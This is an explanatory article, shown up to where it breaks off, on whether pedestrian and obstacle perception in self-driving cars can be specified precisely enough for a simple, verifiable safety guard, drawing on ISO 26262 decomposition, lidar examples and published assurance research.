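# Can machine perception be specified well enough for a simple safety guard to check it?

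## What a guard is and what it would have to check

A safety guard, also called a monitor or checker, is a separate component that checks another system's proposed actions while that system runs, and blocks or replaces any that would be unsafe. Engineers use guards where the main system is too complex to verify. The guard is small and built by conventional methods, and much of the case for the whole machine's safety depends on it.

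The pattern is older than machine learning. The Boeing 777 runs a complex flight controller alongside a simpler one that follows the control laws of the earlier 747 and keeps the aircraft within that older design's limits. *Certified Control* (Jackson, Richmond and colleagues, 2021), a proposal for guarding self-driving cars, describes this example. Railways and nuclear plants have similar arrangements. *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation* (Koopman and Wagner, 2016) similarly recommended separating the most complex autonomy functions in automated vehicles from simpler safety functions.

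In a car, a learned driving system might take in data from cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses) and propose an action many times a second, such as staying in lane at 60 kilometres an hour. The guard would then calculate the car's stopping distance, which is about 28 metres at that speed, assuming half a second of delay and braking at 7 metres per second squared. If the road ahead is clear for that distance, the guard would pass the proposal to the controls; otherwise, it would command the brakes.

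The arithmetic in this example is easy to verify, but "clear" is harder to check because the guard needs a picture of the car's surroundings before it can apply the arithmetic. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, call this picture the local model. They compare the car with a drone that must stay inside a fixed block of airspace. A conventional navigation system can locate the drone, and a conventional guidance system can turn it back. The drone can therefore have an assured guard, which engineers build and verify by conventional methods, with no machine learning in its perception or its decisions. The car's guard also needs information about other road users, which most developers obtain from neural networks.

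### Integrity levels, and who carries them

Safety standards grade how rigorously developers must work on each function. ISO 26262, the standard for electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, uses Automotive Safety Integrity Levels (ASILs), which run from A (least demanding) to D (most demanding). Developers identify a function's hazards and rate each one by how badly it could injure people, how often the situation arises and how well a driver could still control it. They assign the resulting level to a safety goal, and it applies to every requirement they derive from that goal. A function that needs no special safety measures is labeled QM (quality management), which means developers follow ordinary good practice. Industrial machinery has its own scales, SIL and PL.

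A higher ASIL brings more obligations. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, a 2018 assessment by Salay and Czarnecki, counts 83 software methods in ISO 26262, and how strongly the standard recommends each one depends on the ASIL. For example, *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) reports that graceful degradation is the only mechanism the standard highly recommends at ASIL C for handling errors in the software architecture, and that at ASIL D it also highly recommends independent parallel redundancy.

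*Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (Morikawa and Matsubara, 2020) concludes that the development of a neural network cannot directly meet the standards' requirements, because the network's outputs can be wrong even when its developers have followed a reliable process perfectly. ISO 26262 offers a way around this called decomposition, in which a developer replaces one requirement with two redundant ones that can have lower ratings. According to *Architecting Safe Automated Driving with Legacy Platforms* (2020), an ASIL D requirement can be split into C plus A or B plus B, and a requirement at any level can be split into one at the same level plus one at QM.

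That last option is the one that matters for guards. Suppose the car must not drive into an obstacle in its lane, and this requirement is rated ASIL D. The developer then assigns ASIL D to the guard and QM to the learned driving system. Morikawa and Matsubara describe this as one of the most popular safety measures. *Safely Entering the Deep* (2018), a review of how carmakers might verify machine learning, reports the same proposal under the name "safety cage".

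*On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) explains that the split is valid only if each element can satisfy the original requirement by itself and the two are sufficiently independent. If they are not independent, both requirements return to the original level, according to *ASIL-Decomposition and Related DFA for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019). So the guard cannot just use the learned system's list of obstacles, because one perception error would then defeat both elements, and the learned perception would be back at ASIL D. The guard has to check independently whether the road is clear, and the whole safety claim depends on that check being right, because the QM element does not count in the safety argument.

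An ASIL D label records how carefully people developed a guard, but it doesn't establish whether the guard can detect what it needs to. The part of ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018) that governs decomposition excludes the "nominal performance" of systems from its scope. A sensor that works exactly as built but gets no usable reflection from a dark coat has not malfunctioned. ISO 21448, a companion standard on the safety of the intended functionality, covers such limitations.

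### What a specification adds to test examples

A specification defines which outputs are correct for every input in a given domain, including inputs that nobody has tried. A test example covers only one input, so a set of ten million labelled street photographs, though useful, does not define the correct output for a photograph outside the set.

Salay and Czarnecki define a specification in the usual form for software, as a precondition and a postcondition. A function F satisfies the specification if, for *every* input I that meets the precondition, the pair of I and F(I) meets the postcondition. A complete specification allows exactly one output for each input. A partial specification states a condition that every correct output must meet, but meeting it is not enough to make an output correct. The rule "Nothing more than eight feet tall is a pedestrian" is roughly a partial specification,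 because it can expose some wrong answers but cannot confirm a right one.

They also explain why a training set can't replace a specification. It is necessarily incomplete, it may not be representative, and it tends to contain few dangerous situations because they are rare on the road. Training can't replace verification either, because it more or less guarantees that the network is correct on its training examples. Salay and Czarnecki reviewed the verification and testing methods in ISO 26262, weighting each by how strongly the standard recommends it. They found that about half become unusable if a component has no specification, even if engineers can read and understand its internals.

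Bloomfield and Rushby show why testing alone could not practically make up the loss. If a system has run for n hours without failure and nobody knows anything else about it, the chance that it will run another n hours without failure is about even. Aviation requires catastrophic failures to be rarer than about one in a billion hours. Showing that by testing would take around a billion hours, or 115,000 years, and even a thousand copies running in parallel would need more than a century. If examining the design has already made engineers 95 per cent confident that the system contains no faults, they can expect about 10n more hours without failure after the first n. Much of that prior confidence comes from showing that the code does what its specification requires, which engineers cannot do without a specification.

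Safety requires more than a specification. Bloomfield and Rushby separate two tasks. The first, which they call correctness, is to show that the code meets the specification. The second, which they call intent, is to show that the specification meets the system's safety requirements, which must in turn cover the real hazards. Mathematics can often finish the first task, but the second involves the physical world and people's judgement about it.

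In *Certified Control*, Jackson and colleagues proved that their lidar checker's code correctly applies a rule about the distance and spacing of laser reflections. The rule concerns only size and shape, so a paper bag and a falling rock can look identical to the checker, and a tall, very thin object can stand in the road without breaking the rule. Both can happen when the code works exactly as proved, so the proof does not establish that the car will not hit anything that matters.

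### One scene, five claims

A person is pushing a bicycle across an unlit road, 28 metres ahead of a car. The scene resembles the fatal collision in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018, when an Uber test vehicle struck a woman walking a bicycle. A guard, or the learned system it watches, could make several claims about what is there.

| Claim | What sensing supplies | What judgement adds |
|---|---|---|
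| A pulse came back from here | The lidar times a laser pulse; a round trip of about 190 nanoseconds means 28 metres | Very little beyond trust in the clock, the calibration and the threshold for counting a reflection |
| Something occupies this space | Several reflections close together and above the road surface, perhaps over several scans | That they come from a solid thing, and not from spray, snow, exhaust or the road itself |
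| This space is free | Reflections from beyond the space, along lines of sight that cover all of it | How small an object may go unnoticed, and what to conclude where no pulse returned |
| This is a pedestrian | Shape, size and movement, usually with a camera image, which is poor in the dark | Membership of a human category; someone pushing a bicycle could pass for a pedestrian, a cyclist or neither |
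| This pedestrian will step out | A track of positions over time, and posture if the sensors can resolve it | A forecast of what a person intends, which no present reading can confirm |

The second row is an occupancy claim, the third a free-space claim and the fourth a class claim. Occupancy and free-space claims need different evidence, even though they look like opposites. An occupancy claim is about one object, so a handful of good reflections from the person's coat can establish it, whatever the sensor has missed elsewhere. A free-space claim is true only if the region contains no object larger than a stated size, so it is false if the sensor has overlooked even one.

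An occupancy claim can justify braking, but a guard lets the car proceed nearly all the time, and for that it relies on the free-space claim. An empty list of detected obstacles is not enough to support this claim, because the list is also empty when the sensor is blind. Jackson and colleagues point out that each lidar reflection supplies some positive evidence, since a pulse that bounced off a wall 40 metres away had an uninterrupted path to the wall. Enough such paths, spaced closely across the lane, rule out any obstacle wider and taller than the gaps between them.

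The claim needs a stated size because of the gaps between beams. If neighbouring beams are 0.2 degrees apart, they are about 10 centimetres apart at 28 metres. A person's torso will interrupt several of them, but a bicycle frame is mostly empty space and might interrupt very few. The guard also needs a rule for interpreting beams that never return, since the pulse may have gone into open sky, been absorbed by a dark surface, or been deflected by a mirror-like one.

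The guard can therefore make two kinds of error. A missed detection is a failure to report an object that is there, which here means the guard approves an action that runs the person over. A false alarm is an intervention when the proposed action was safe, such as an emergency stop for a cloud of exhaust. Misclassifying the person as a vehicle is neither error, provided the guard still reports the space as occupied and brakes.

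False alarms can be dangerous as well as annoying. ISO 26262 tacitly assumes that a vehicle is safe once it has detected a fault and switched the function off. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* observes that this does not hold for automated vehicles, which have to keep operating. A car that stops suddenly on a motorway for no reason endangers the people behind it. Requiring more evidence before braking reduces false alarms but causes more missed detections. A useful guard has to keep both errors rare and still be simple enough to verify.

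### The two positions

One position is that an assured guard has no specification to check perception against. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, 2020), the report of a British and Japanese research project, finds that the specifications of cameras, lidar and sensor fusion are "not amenable to formalization of constraints that can be proved". Jackson and colleagues say that developers use machine learning for perception precisely because no one has a succinct statement of what the output should be for each input. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024), a survey, adds that in various applications only machine learning can solve essential perception tasks. Part of the argument is that human categories such as "pedestrian" may resist definition by rules. On this view, using the broader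 category "obstacle" does not obviously avoid the problem, because a guard that is fit for traffic must still tell snow from a solid object and a paper bag from a rock. Each such distinction requires some of the judgement that the guard was meant to do without, and a guard that makes none of them will brake too often or too late.

The opposite position is that a guard can avoid hitting a thing without knowing what it is. Salay and Czarnecki accept that "detect all pedestrians within 10 meters" cannot be completely specified, but hold that "detect obstacles within 10 meters" can be, and that programmers can implement it with suitable sensors and signal processing. Pedestrians are obstacles, so a car that detects every obstacle detects every pedestrian, which is enough to avoid them. A conventionally programmed detector can then enforce safety limits, and the learned system can do the more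 sophisticated driving within them. An obstacle's class would still matter for predicting how it will move, or for choosing what to hit when a collision is unavoidable. Bloomfield and Rushby do not settle on this view, but they report a further argument for it. Many different circumstances lead to accidents, but in the last second a car can essentially only brake or swerve, so a guard may have little use for the details.

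## Whether "pedestrian" can be defined well enough to specify

Both sides of the dispute accept that nobody can completely specify "detect all pedestrians within 10 meters". They take this from an argument that engineers and computer scientists developed between 2012 and 2018, which runs as follows:

1. ISO 26262 relies on developers checking each stage of a design against a complete specification from the stage before.
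2. A car that drives among people has to recognise things by human categories, such as "pedestrian".
3. Rules capture human categories only in part, and examples have to supply the rest.
4. A set of examples is not a specification.
5. Developers therefore cannot verify pedestrian recognition in the way that ISO 26262 requires.

### A gap between the safety goal and the software

The argument goes back to a 2012 paper, *Challenges in applying the ISO 26262 for driver assistance systems*. In it, Spanfelner, Richter and four colleagues, engineers at the parts maker Bosch and the testing company TÜV SÜD, asked whether carmakers could apply the new standard to functions such as automatic emergency braking.

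ISO 26262 arranges development in the shape of a V. On the way down, developers turn safety goals into system requirements, then into software requirements, a design and finally code. Each layer is the specification for the one below. On the way up, they test each piece of the system against the matching layer. Checking a layer means showing that it adds detail without contradicting the one above, which is possible only if the layer above defines the right behaviour for every input.

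Each step down also requires knowledge about the world. Spanfelner and colleagues discuss the safety goal of preventing unintended emergency braking. Developers might turn this into the requirement that the car must not brake unless it has detected an obstacle, which already involves deciding what "unintended" means. They must then define an obstacle in terms of radar or camera signals, and they cannot do this completely. Every signal has a correct classification, but developers know it only for the samples they have collected, and even thousands of hours of classified video cover a very small part of all driving situations.

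Developers fill this gap by choosing a general-purpose formula and tuning its parameters until it fits the samples. Spanfelner and colleagues illustrate the danger with sample points on a sine curve. A straight line can pass close to all the points, but no choice of parameters will turn it into a sine curve, so it may be badly wrong elsewhere. Conventional verification does not expose this mistake, because confirming that every artificial neuron in a network works correctly does not show whether the car brakes for obstacles.

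The 2012 paper uses obstacles and vehicles as its examples. For instance, a radar that cannot measure height may mistake a drinks can or a drain cover for a car. This version of the argument is about the gap between a signal and an object, which would remain even if "pedestrian" were perfectly defined. Replacing "pedestrian" with "obstacle" would not necessarily close the gap either.

### Human categories and the evidence from psychology

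Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki introduced the pedestrian example in *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017). They asked what the specification for recognising a pedestrian would be, and suggested that functions of this kind "may be inherently unspecifiable". The problem they identified is quite narrow. Developers can state "identify pedestrians" as a high-level requirement, trace it to the hazards it addresses, and specify what training data to collect, but they lack a rule for deciding whether an image shows a pedestrian.

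Salay and Czarnecki later proposed adding a decision point to the standard. Before using machine learning, developers would have to assess whether conventional programming could acceptably meet the safety requirement and, if so, use it instead. The main test would be whether anyone can completely specify the requirement.

In their 2006 review, *Comparing Exemplar- and Rule-Based Theories of Categorization*, Rouder and Ratcliff asked whether people sort things by abstract rules or by comparing them with remembered examples, known as exemplars. In experiments, participants did both, using rules when items were easy to confuse and exemplars when items were distinct. Rouder and Ratcliff suggest that people begin with rules and gradually learn which features tell the items apart, after which they can store items as exemplars and classify new ones without a rule.

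These findings concern how people classify things, and they support a weaker claim than the argument needs. Someone may recognise a triangle by its likeness to other triangles, but a triangle still has an exact definition. Given the review, engineers are unlikely to recover a complete rule by studying how people use the word "pedestrian", but someone could still stipulate one. A traffic law could state that a person in a wheelchair counts as a pedestrian and a person riding a bicycle does not, and courts could apply that definition regardless of how people classify pedestrians in their heads.

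Later papers state the conclusion more firmly. Hoss, Scholtes and Eckstein (2021), in *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving*, cite Salay and his co-authors for the view that perception is "not fully specifiable", and infer that perception testing is in general incomplete. Shahbeigi and Hawkins (2025), in *Specifying Safety Requirements for Machine Learning Components in Autonomous Systems*, call "pedestrian" "an inherently unspecifiable concept". They leave out the 2017 qualifier "may be", although the psychological evidence does not justify removing it.

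Shahbeigi and Hawkins also give a reason to doubt the labelled examples. They cite an experiment in which people labelled the same web pages twice, four weeks apart, and on average agreed with only 81 per cent of their own earlier labels. If labels for street scenes vary in the same way, a training set mixes several slightly different concepts. Labelling web pages probably takes more judgement than labelling pedestrians, so pedestrian labels may well be more consistent.

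### Wheelchairs, costumes and posters

A complete definition of "pedestrian" needs a condition that is both necessary and sufficient, meaning that every pedestrian meets it and nothing else does. Salay and Czarnecki offer a condition that is only sufficient: an object with two legs, two arms, a torso and a head, appropriately connected and in a standing posture. Anything that meets it is very probably a pedestrian, but many pedestrians do not meet it. The table below applies it to some difficult cases.

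| Case | Does it meet the body-part condition? | Would people who know the facts disagree about what it is? | What should the car do? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheelchair user | No, because the person is seated | No | Avoid the person |
| Person in a bulky animal costume | Perhaps not, if the costume hides the limbs | No | Avoid the person |
| Person lying in the road | No | No, though "pedestrian" may be the wrong word | Avoid the person |
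| Life-size poster of a person | It appears to, in a camera image | No | Ignore the picture, but avoid the wall behind it |
| Person getting off a bicycle | Perhaps | Yes, between pedestrian and cyclist | Avoid the person |

Only the person getting off a bicycle is a borderline case of "pedestrian", and the car should avoid that person either way. In the other cases, anyone who knows the facts can tell whether a pedestrian is there, but it is hard to tell from an image.

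Writing the condition in formal logic doesn't remove this difficulty. Salay and Czarnecki give a formula that requires two distinct legs, two distinct arms, a torso and a head. The formula is exact, but a program that receives an array of pixels cannot evaluate it until someone defines "leg" and "torso" in terms of pixels, which are as hard to specify as "pedestrian". They call this the grounding problem.

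As a remedy, Salay and Czarnecki suggest describing a person with a jointed wire-frame figure, which a program can try to fit to an image. An existing method, the deformable part model, works similarly. Developers still train this model partly from examples, so part of the specification is itself learned. They accept this because a human can inspect the figure and understand what it covers.

### Three meanings of "cannot be specified"

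The phrase "cannot be specified" can mean three different things in this debate.

It can mean that no definition, however it is worded, sorts every case correctly. The research on categories is relevant to this meaning, and stipulating a definition largely solves the problem.

Saying that "pedestrian" cannot be specified can mean that it has no formal definition over sensor data. Everyone may agree on what a pedestrian is while nobody can write down which arrays of pixels, or which sets of laser reflections, contain one. Sometimes the data do not contain enough information to decide. If a photograph of a person and a photograph of a poster showing a person are identical, no rule that uses only the photograph can classify both correctly. The gap that Spanfelner and colleagues described and the grounding problem are both problems of this kind.

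It can also mean that there is no easy check. The shortest route through several thousand towns has an exact definition, but nobody knows a method that can always confirm quickly that a given route is the shortest. Similarly, a wire-frame definition of a person might be exact and readable, but fitting it to images many times a second could take a program too complex to verify.

A guard needs a simple check, which might require only a partial specification of "pedestrian". The psychological evidence and the analysis of ISO 26262 both concern complete specifications of a category, so neither rules out such a check.

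### What a height limit can catch

*An Analysis of ISO 26262* gives the example rule that a pedestrian must be less than nine feet (2.74 metres) tall, and suggests using it to filter out false detections. Salay and Czarnecki later lower the limit to eight feet and claim only that the rule very probably holds. Robert Wadlow, the tallest man on record, was 8 feet 11 inches, so he would have broken the later rule, and a person on stilts could break both.

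Height is fairly easy to measure. If a lidar shows that an object is 20 metres away and spans 10 degrees from bottom to top, the object is about 3.5 metres tall. Suppose a guard measures everything that the learned detector reports as a pedestrian, and rejects the report if the object is nine feet tall or more. The detector could make four kinds of mistake:

- It reports an advertising column 3.5 metres tall as a pedestrian. The guard rejects the report.
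- It reports a postbox 1.6 metres tall as a pedestrian. The postbox is under nine feet, so the false report passes.
- It classifies a person as a postbox. The guard checks only reported pedestrians, so it does not examine this answer.
- It reports nothing where a person is standing. The guard has no object to measure.

The check catches only the first mistake. Like any partial specification, the rule cannot confirm that a report is right. It also does not require the detector to report anything, so a detector that never reported a pedestrian would satisfy it on every input.

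The height check can therefore remove some false reports, but it cannot find a missed person, which is usually the more dangerous error. It can even cause that error if the lidar processing merges a person with the lamp post behind them, because the measured height may then exceed nine feet, and the guard will reject a correct report.

A guard could find people the detector missed by using a sufficient condition for being a pedestrian. If an object meets the condition and the detector has not reported a pedestrian, the detector is very probably wrong. But the sufficient condition that Salay and Czarnecki offer involves legs and heads, which a simple measurement cannot identify, so checking it requires much of the recognition ability that the guard was supposed to do without. The condition in their examples that is easy to check exposes false reports rather than missed people.

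Salay and Czarnecki also describe a more cautious use of the height limit. When the learned detector has low confidence that an object is a pedestrian, the car still treats it as one if it is under eight feet tall, and plans for unpredictable movement. They consider it unrealistic to do this for every object. The fallback doesn't help if the car fails to detect a pedestrian at all, or if the detector classifies a pedestrian as something else with high confidence.

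Other partial specifications concern how a detector's answers should relate to each other. Moving a pedestrian slightly to the right in an image should not change the answer, and neither should adding snow. In symbols, F(g(I)) = F(I) for every image I, where F is the detector and g is the change. Developers can use these rules to create new training images and to test whether a detector is consistent. But a detector that misses a pedestrian in every version of an image also passes the test, because its answers are consistent. Context can also supply rules, such as that a figure in a shop window may be a mannequin.

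Shahbeigi and Hawkins see partial specification as the practical approach, though they acknowledge that it is hard to say how much is enough. They expect monitoring during operation to address what the specification leaves out. Salay and Czarnecki's analysis suggests a limit to this, because a monitor that checks outputs against a partial specification can find only the errors that specification covers. To find other errors, the monitor would need a different claim to check, and probably separate sensor data.

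### Whether a guard needs the definition

Engineers specify many things without defining them. An airbag must open in an accident and stay shut otherwise, but carmakers do not need a definition of "accident" that covers every case. Spanfelner and colleagues explain that carmakers instead use a measurable substitute, whether acceleration in a certain direction exceeds a threshold. This specification is complete because it fixes an output for every reading, but it is occasionally wrong. In a case that reached Germany's Federal Court of Justice in 2009, a pothole produced the same acceleration as a crash, and the airbag opened and led to an accident.

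Acceleration is a good enough substitute because it separates accidents from ordinary driving in nearly all cases, and engineers can study the exceptions in advance. Nobody has found a single measurement that separates pedestrians from everything else this well. Still, the airbag shows that a useful specification does not have to match a concept exactly, so the lack of a definition of "pedestrian" does not by itself rule out a guard.

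Developers can also specify how often a detector may be wrong. *A Case Study on Defining Traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements* (Shahbeigi, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) requires a lane detector on a US highway to find more than 91% of real markings (recall above 0.910) and more than 99.5% of its detections to be real (precision above 0.995). Developers don't have to define a lane marking in pixels to set these limits, because the people who label the test images decide what counts as one. But a guard cannot use an error rate to tell whether a particular output is correct.

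Another option is to specify the behaviour of the whole vehicle. The computer scientist Seshia asks "How do you specify 'a car'?" in lecture slides, and distinguishes properties of a system from properties of its components. "The car does not hit anyone" is a property of the system. Engineers can test it in a simulator, which holds a complete record of where everyone is. A guard on a real road has no such record and has to act before a collision.

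Vagueness at the edge of a category may also do little harm if the guard errs towards caution. Spanfelner and colleagues make a similar point about airbags, where designers choose a threshold within an ambiguous range that is small enough for the ambiguity to have little practical effect. The edge of "pedestrian" is similarly narrow, and counting a person getting off a bicycle as a pedestrian does no harm. The harder cases come from poor data. In heavy rain at 80 metres, many objects could be hard to identify, and a guard that brakes for all of them will brake far too often.

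Which error is safer also depends on whether a human is driving. In Spanfelner and colleagues' main example, the system must not brake unless a collision is unavoidable, because a needless stop endangers the traffic behind. A human driver is still in charge, so doing nothing is often the safer choice for the system, but in a driverless car it may mean running someone over. Spanfelner and colleagues expect that detecting more real objects will still mean reporting more false ones, however well developers optimise the system.

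Checking for obstacles instead of pedestrians also handles the hard cases. The wheelchair user, the person in costume and the person lying in the road all take up space, so a car that stays out of occupied space avoids them. A mathematical proof also shows that, under stated assumptions, avoiding collisions does not require classification. This is the best reply to the argument about human categories, because the guard no longer has to identify pedestrians.

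However, "must not be hit" and "takes up space" are different conditions. Spanfelner and colleagues mention the dummy cars that developers use in tests, which look like real cars to a sensor but cause no damage in a collision. A drinks can takes up space too. They also note that false detections could be prevented by making emergency braking respond only to moving objects. That would exclude cans and drain covers, but it would also exclude every stationary car.

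Whether a car must avoid an object depends on properties such as the object's weight and hardness, and on whether it is alive. Position measurements do not reveal these, so a guard that relies on position alone will sometimes stop needlessly.

### Assurance gaps in 2025 and 2026

Recent work by safety researchers puts less weight on definitions. In *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy*, a paper for the 2026 Safety-Critical Systems Symposium, Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2025) ask what developers would need in order to show that autonomous AI systems have integrity comparable to that of conventional safety-critical systems. They call the shortfalls gaps in assurance and look for the causes of uncertainty in the safety argument. On this approach, the lack of a complete specification for "pedestrian" would be one of several causes of that uncertainty.

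Burton and colleagues recommend causal models of the system and its environment. For example, a model might show that low sun causes glare, which reduces contrast in the image and leads the detector to miss a person. With such a model, developers could state more rigorously whether their safety requirements are complete and consistent. Burton and colleagues expect some uncertainty to remain because the systems and their surroundings are complex, so they want developers to keep revising the safety argument and to be open about its strength.

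Spanfelner and colleagues had proposed something similar in 2012. Developers would identify the conditions that impair recognition, test combinations of them, and estimate how often the system would violate its safety goal. They would accept a low enough rate and monitor the vehicles after release. Both proposals aim to limit and disclose the remaining risk instead of requiring a complete specification. That is reasonable for a learned detector with a guard behind it, but less reasonable for the guard. Under ASIL decomposition, the guard has to satisfy the safety requirement by itself, so any remaining doubt about what it can detect is also doubt about the safety of the car.

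## What a simple guard must achieve, and why perception makes it hard

Because the guard has to satisfy the safety requirement alone, it must detect hazards well and be carefully built. Jackson and colleagues set out three demands on a guard and argue that a car's guard is unlikely to meet all three if it uses its own simplified perception. Their argument applies even if the guard checks only for obstacles and doesn't try to identify pedestrians.

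### Three demands on a guard

Jackson and colleagues start from the trusted base, the part of a system that has to work for the system to be safe. Anything outside it can fail without causing an accident, so a small trusted base means less code to verify. One traditional way to keep it small is the Simplex architecture, which runs two controllers in parallel. One performs well but may be too complex to verify, and the other is simple and highly assured. Designers work out a recovery region, the set of states from which the simple controller can always keep the machine safe, and the system switches to that controller at the edge of the region.

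Simplex duplicates only the controller. The software that turns raw sensor data into a picture of the surroundings serves both controllers, so it stays in the trusted base. In a car, that software usually includes large neural networks. An obvious remedy is to give the guard its own, simpler perception. Jackson and colleagues found this attractive at first, but concluded that it would not work because the guard has to be:

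- **Verifiable:** small and simple enough for formal verification or exhaustive testing.
- **Tolerant:** it intervenes only when the proposed action would be a safety risk, so it raises few false alarms.
- **Sensitive:** it keeps the car safe across a wide range of typical conditions, so it misses few hazards. Reducing the severity of a collision that it could have prevented is not enough.

A guard can easily meet some of these demands by giving up another. A guard that never lets the car move is verifiable and sensitive, and one that never intervenes is verifiable and tolerant. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, which consists of formal rules about who must give way and keep their distance, can be both tolerant and sensitive. But it relies on the car's full perception system, which is probably too complex to verify. Automatic emergency braking uses a much simpler sensor, but it may brake too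 late to prevent a collision.

Handing control to a human driver does not remove the need for tolerance either. People become less alert as they supervise an automated system, so an unnecessary handover is itself risky.

### A guard in the snow

Jackson and colleagues illustrate the conflict with a lidar guard in falling snow. Some laser pulses bounce off snowflakes close to the car. The guard could run an algorithm that separates flakes from solid objects, but they expect this to make the guard too complex to verify. A simpler guard would intervene when the share of lidar points within some critical distance reached a threshold, and they consider thresholds of 10 and 90 per cent.

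Suppose the guard watches a 7-square-metre window across the lane, 3.5 metres wide and 2 metres tall. A motorcycle and its rider, seen from behind, might block 0.6 square metres of the window and return about 9 per cent of the points. The back of a car might block 2.7 square metres and return 39 per cent. In heavy snow, nearby flakes might return 15 per cent.

| Scene | Share of near points | Guard set at 10 per cent | Guard set at 90 per cent |
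|---|---|---|---|
| Clear air, motorcycle ahead | 9 per cent | Drives on and hits it | Drives on and hits it |
| Clear air, stopped car ahead | 39 per cent | Brakes correctly | Drives on and hits it |
| Heavy snow, empty road | 15 per cent | Brakes needlessly | Drives on correctly |

No threshold gets all three scenes right, because the guard would need a threshold of 9 per cent or lower to catch the motorcycle, and it would then stop for snow on an empty road.

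*Certified Control* attributes needless stops in snow to the 90 per cent threshold, but its wording appears to be reversed. A guard that brakes only when 90 per cent of points are near would hardly ever stop. The remark makes sense if 90 per cent of points must be *clear* before the car may proceed, because the guard would then brake when more than 10 per cent are near. On either reading, a count of near points cannot distinguish snow from a motorcycle.

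### Plausible, but not proved

The example rules out guards that only count near points, but a guard could use other simple features. Snowflakes are scattered while reflections from a motorcycle are close together, so a guard that ignored isolated points could use a low threshold even in snow. Jackson and colleagues' main controller filters snow in roughly this way, by labelling a point as snow if it has few neighbours compared with the average.

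Such a filter may not be too complex to verify. The controller that filters the snow has 2,162 lines of code, against 32 for the guard that Jackson and colleagues verified. But only 98 of those 2,162 lines were written for the task, and the rest belong to two general-purpose libraries. Jackson and colleagues also mention seL4, an operating-system kernel of about 10,000 lines. Its developers verified it with about 200,000 lines of proof, which took 25 to 30 person-years. By that standard, verifying a snow filter would take a lot of work but would be possible.

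The harder problem is that such a proof could show that the code removes every point with few neighbours, but not that every such point is snow. In tests with a one-tenth-scale car, Jackson and colleagues used plastic cables to represent fallen branches, and altered the controller so that it wrongly filtered them out. If a guard relied on a filter with this flaw, the car could hit a branch even though the guard's code had been verified. To avoid this, they propose that the main system select lidar evidence that the road is clear and that the guard only check that evidence.

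Jackson and colleagues write only that it "seems" the three properties cannot be achieved together. Tolerance and sensitivity are also matters of degree. *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (2022) proposes three measures for monitors of learned components. Safety gain is how much safer the monitor makes the system, residual hazard is the danger that remains compared with an ideal system, and availability cost is how much useful operation the monitor prevents. To prove that the three properties conflict, someone would have to set limits on residual hazard and availability cost and show that no verifiable guard can stay within both.

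There is also evidence that a guard can be verifiable and sensitive to a stated degree. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) describes a lidar guard that detects only whether an obstacle exists, with a proved minimum detectable obstacle height at each distance. Whether such a guard can also meet the demand for tolerance is still in doubt. The wider problem also remains open. The review *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes the core difficulty as turning formal safety rules into mechanisms that still work when perception is noisy and sensors respond late.

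### Guards with and without learned perception

*Models are Central to AI Assurance* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) raises a similar concern by comparing ways to arrange a guard. The guard on the drone described earlier needs only the drone's position, but a guard on a car in traffic needs a local model that includes other road users. The arrangements differ mainly in where the guard gets that model.

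In one arrangement, the guard simulates each proposed action in the main system's local model and checks that the result is safe. Engineers can assure this guard's logic by conventional methods, even if the main system chooses its actions with machine learning. The guard will reject a turn across a cyclist's path if the model includes the cyclist, but will approve it if learned perception has left the cyclist out.

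Another arrangement gives the guard its own simple sensor and an elementary model. Bloomfield and Rushby compare this to automatic emergency braking, which combines a sensor such as radar with control laws based on how the vehicle moves. They think engineers can provide strong assurance for such a guard in limited conditions, but they list several objections:

- It may brake when the main system was already planning another way to avoid the object.
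- It may brake hard where a small, earlier reduction in speed would have been enough.
- It does nothing about other kinds of hazard.
- Sudden braking may cause a rear-end collision.

The guard can also have its own learned perception, built differently from the main system's. It can then recognise much more, but it is no longer an assured guard. Its value depends on the two learned systems failing in different situations. Bloomfield and Rushby note that systems with diverse components are generally more reliable, but that it is hard to show how much diversity helps in a particular case. In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (2025), they accept a guard with learned perception as a possibility, because perception is difficult without AI. They want research into AI-based checkers that are demonstrably more reliable than the systems they check.

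One way to try to avoid the choice is to give the guard a coarser model, which treats all objects alike and puts a "safety box" around each one that the car must not enter. In their longer report on assurance, Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that such a model would be easier to assure. The coarser model removes one source of error, since the guard can no longer misclassify a pedestrian as a postbox. But software still has to determine which reflections belong to the same object, which come from spray or snow, and how far the object extends beyond the side facing the sensor. The size of the box also depends on how the object might move. A box large enough for a child who might run into the road would be needlessly large for a bollard, and the guard cannot tell them apart without some form of classification.

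In the long term, Bloomfield and Rushby prefer to make the main system's local model trustworthy. They suggest predictive processing, which some scientists believe human perception uses. The system uses its current model to predict what its sensors will report next, and corrects the model when the prediction is wrong. A large error, such as an obstruction appearing where the model had clear road, triggers a slower and more careful process. But the approach still depends on the sensors. If the model shows an empty road and the lidar gets no reflection from a person's dark coat, the prediction may appear correct.

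### What a possibly perfect guard is worth

A simple guard offers a large benefit if engineers can make it work. Littlewood and Rushby (2012) explain the benefit mathematically in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*. Their work grew out of the protection system for Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station. Its primary system has about 100,000 lines of software and was allowed to fail on no more than 1 in 1,000 demands (occasions when the reactor has to shut down). The secondary system is much simpler and hard-wired, and either system can shut down the reactor.

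Assessors cannot normally multiply the failure probabilities of two such systems, which engineers call channels. Two channels that each fail on 1 in 1,000 demands will fail together on 1 in a million only if their failures are independent. Some demands are harder than others, so when one channel fails, the other is more likely to fail too. If both always fail on the same demands, the whole system fails on 1 in 1,000, the same as one channel alone.

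Littlewood and Rushby avoid this problem by asking instead how likely the simple channel is to be imperfect, meaning that it would fail on at least one demand. A perfect channel never fails from a design fault, however long it operates.

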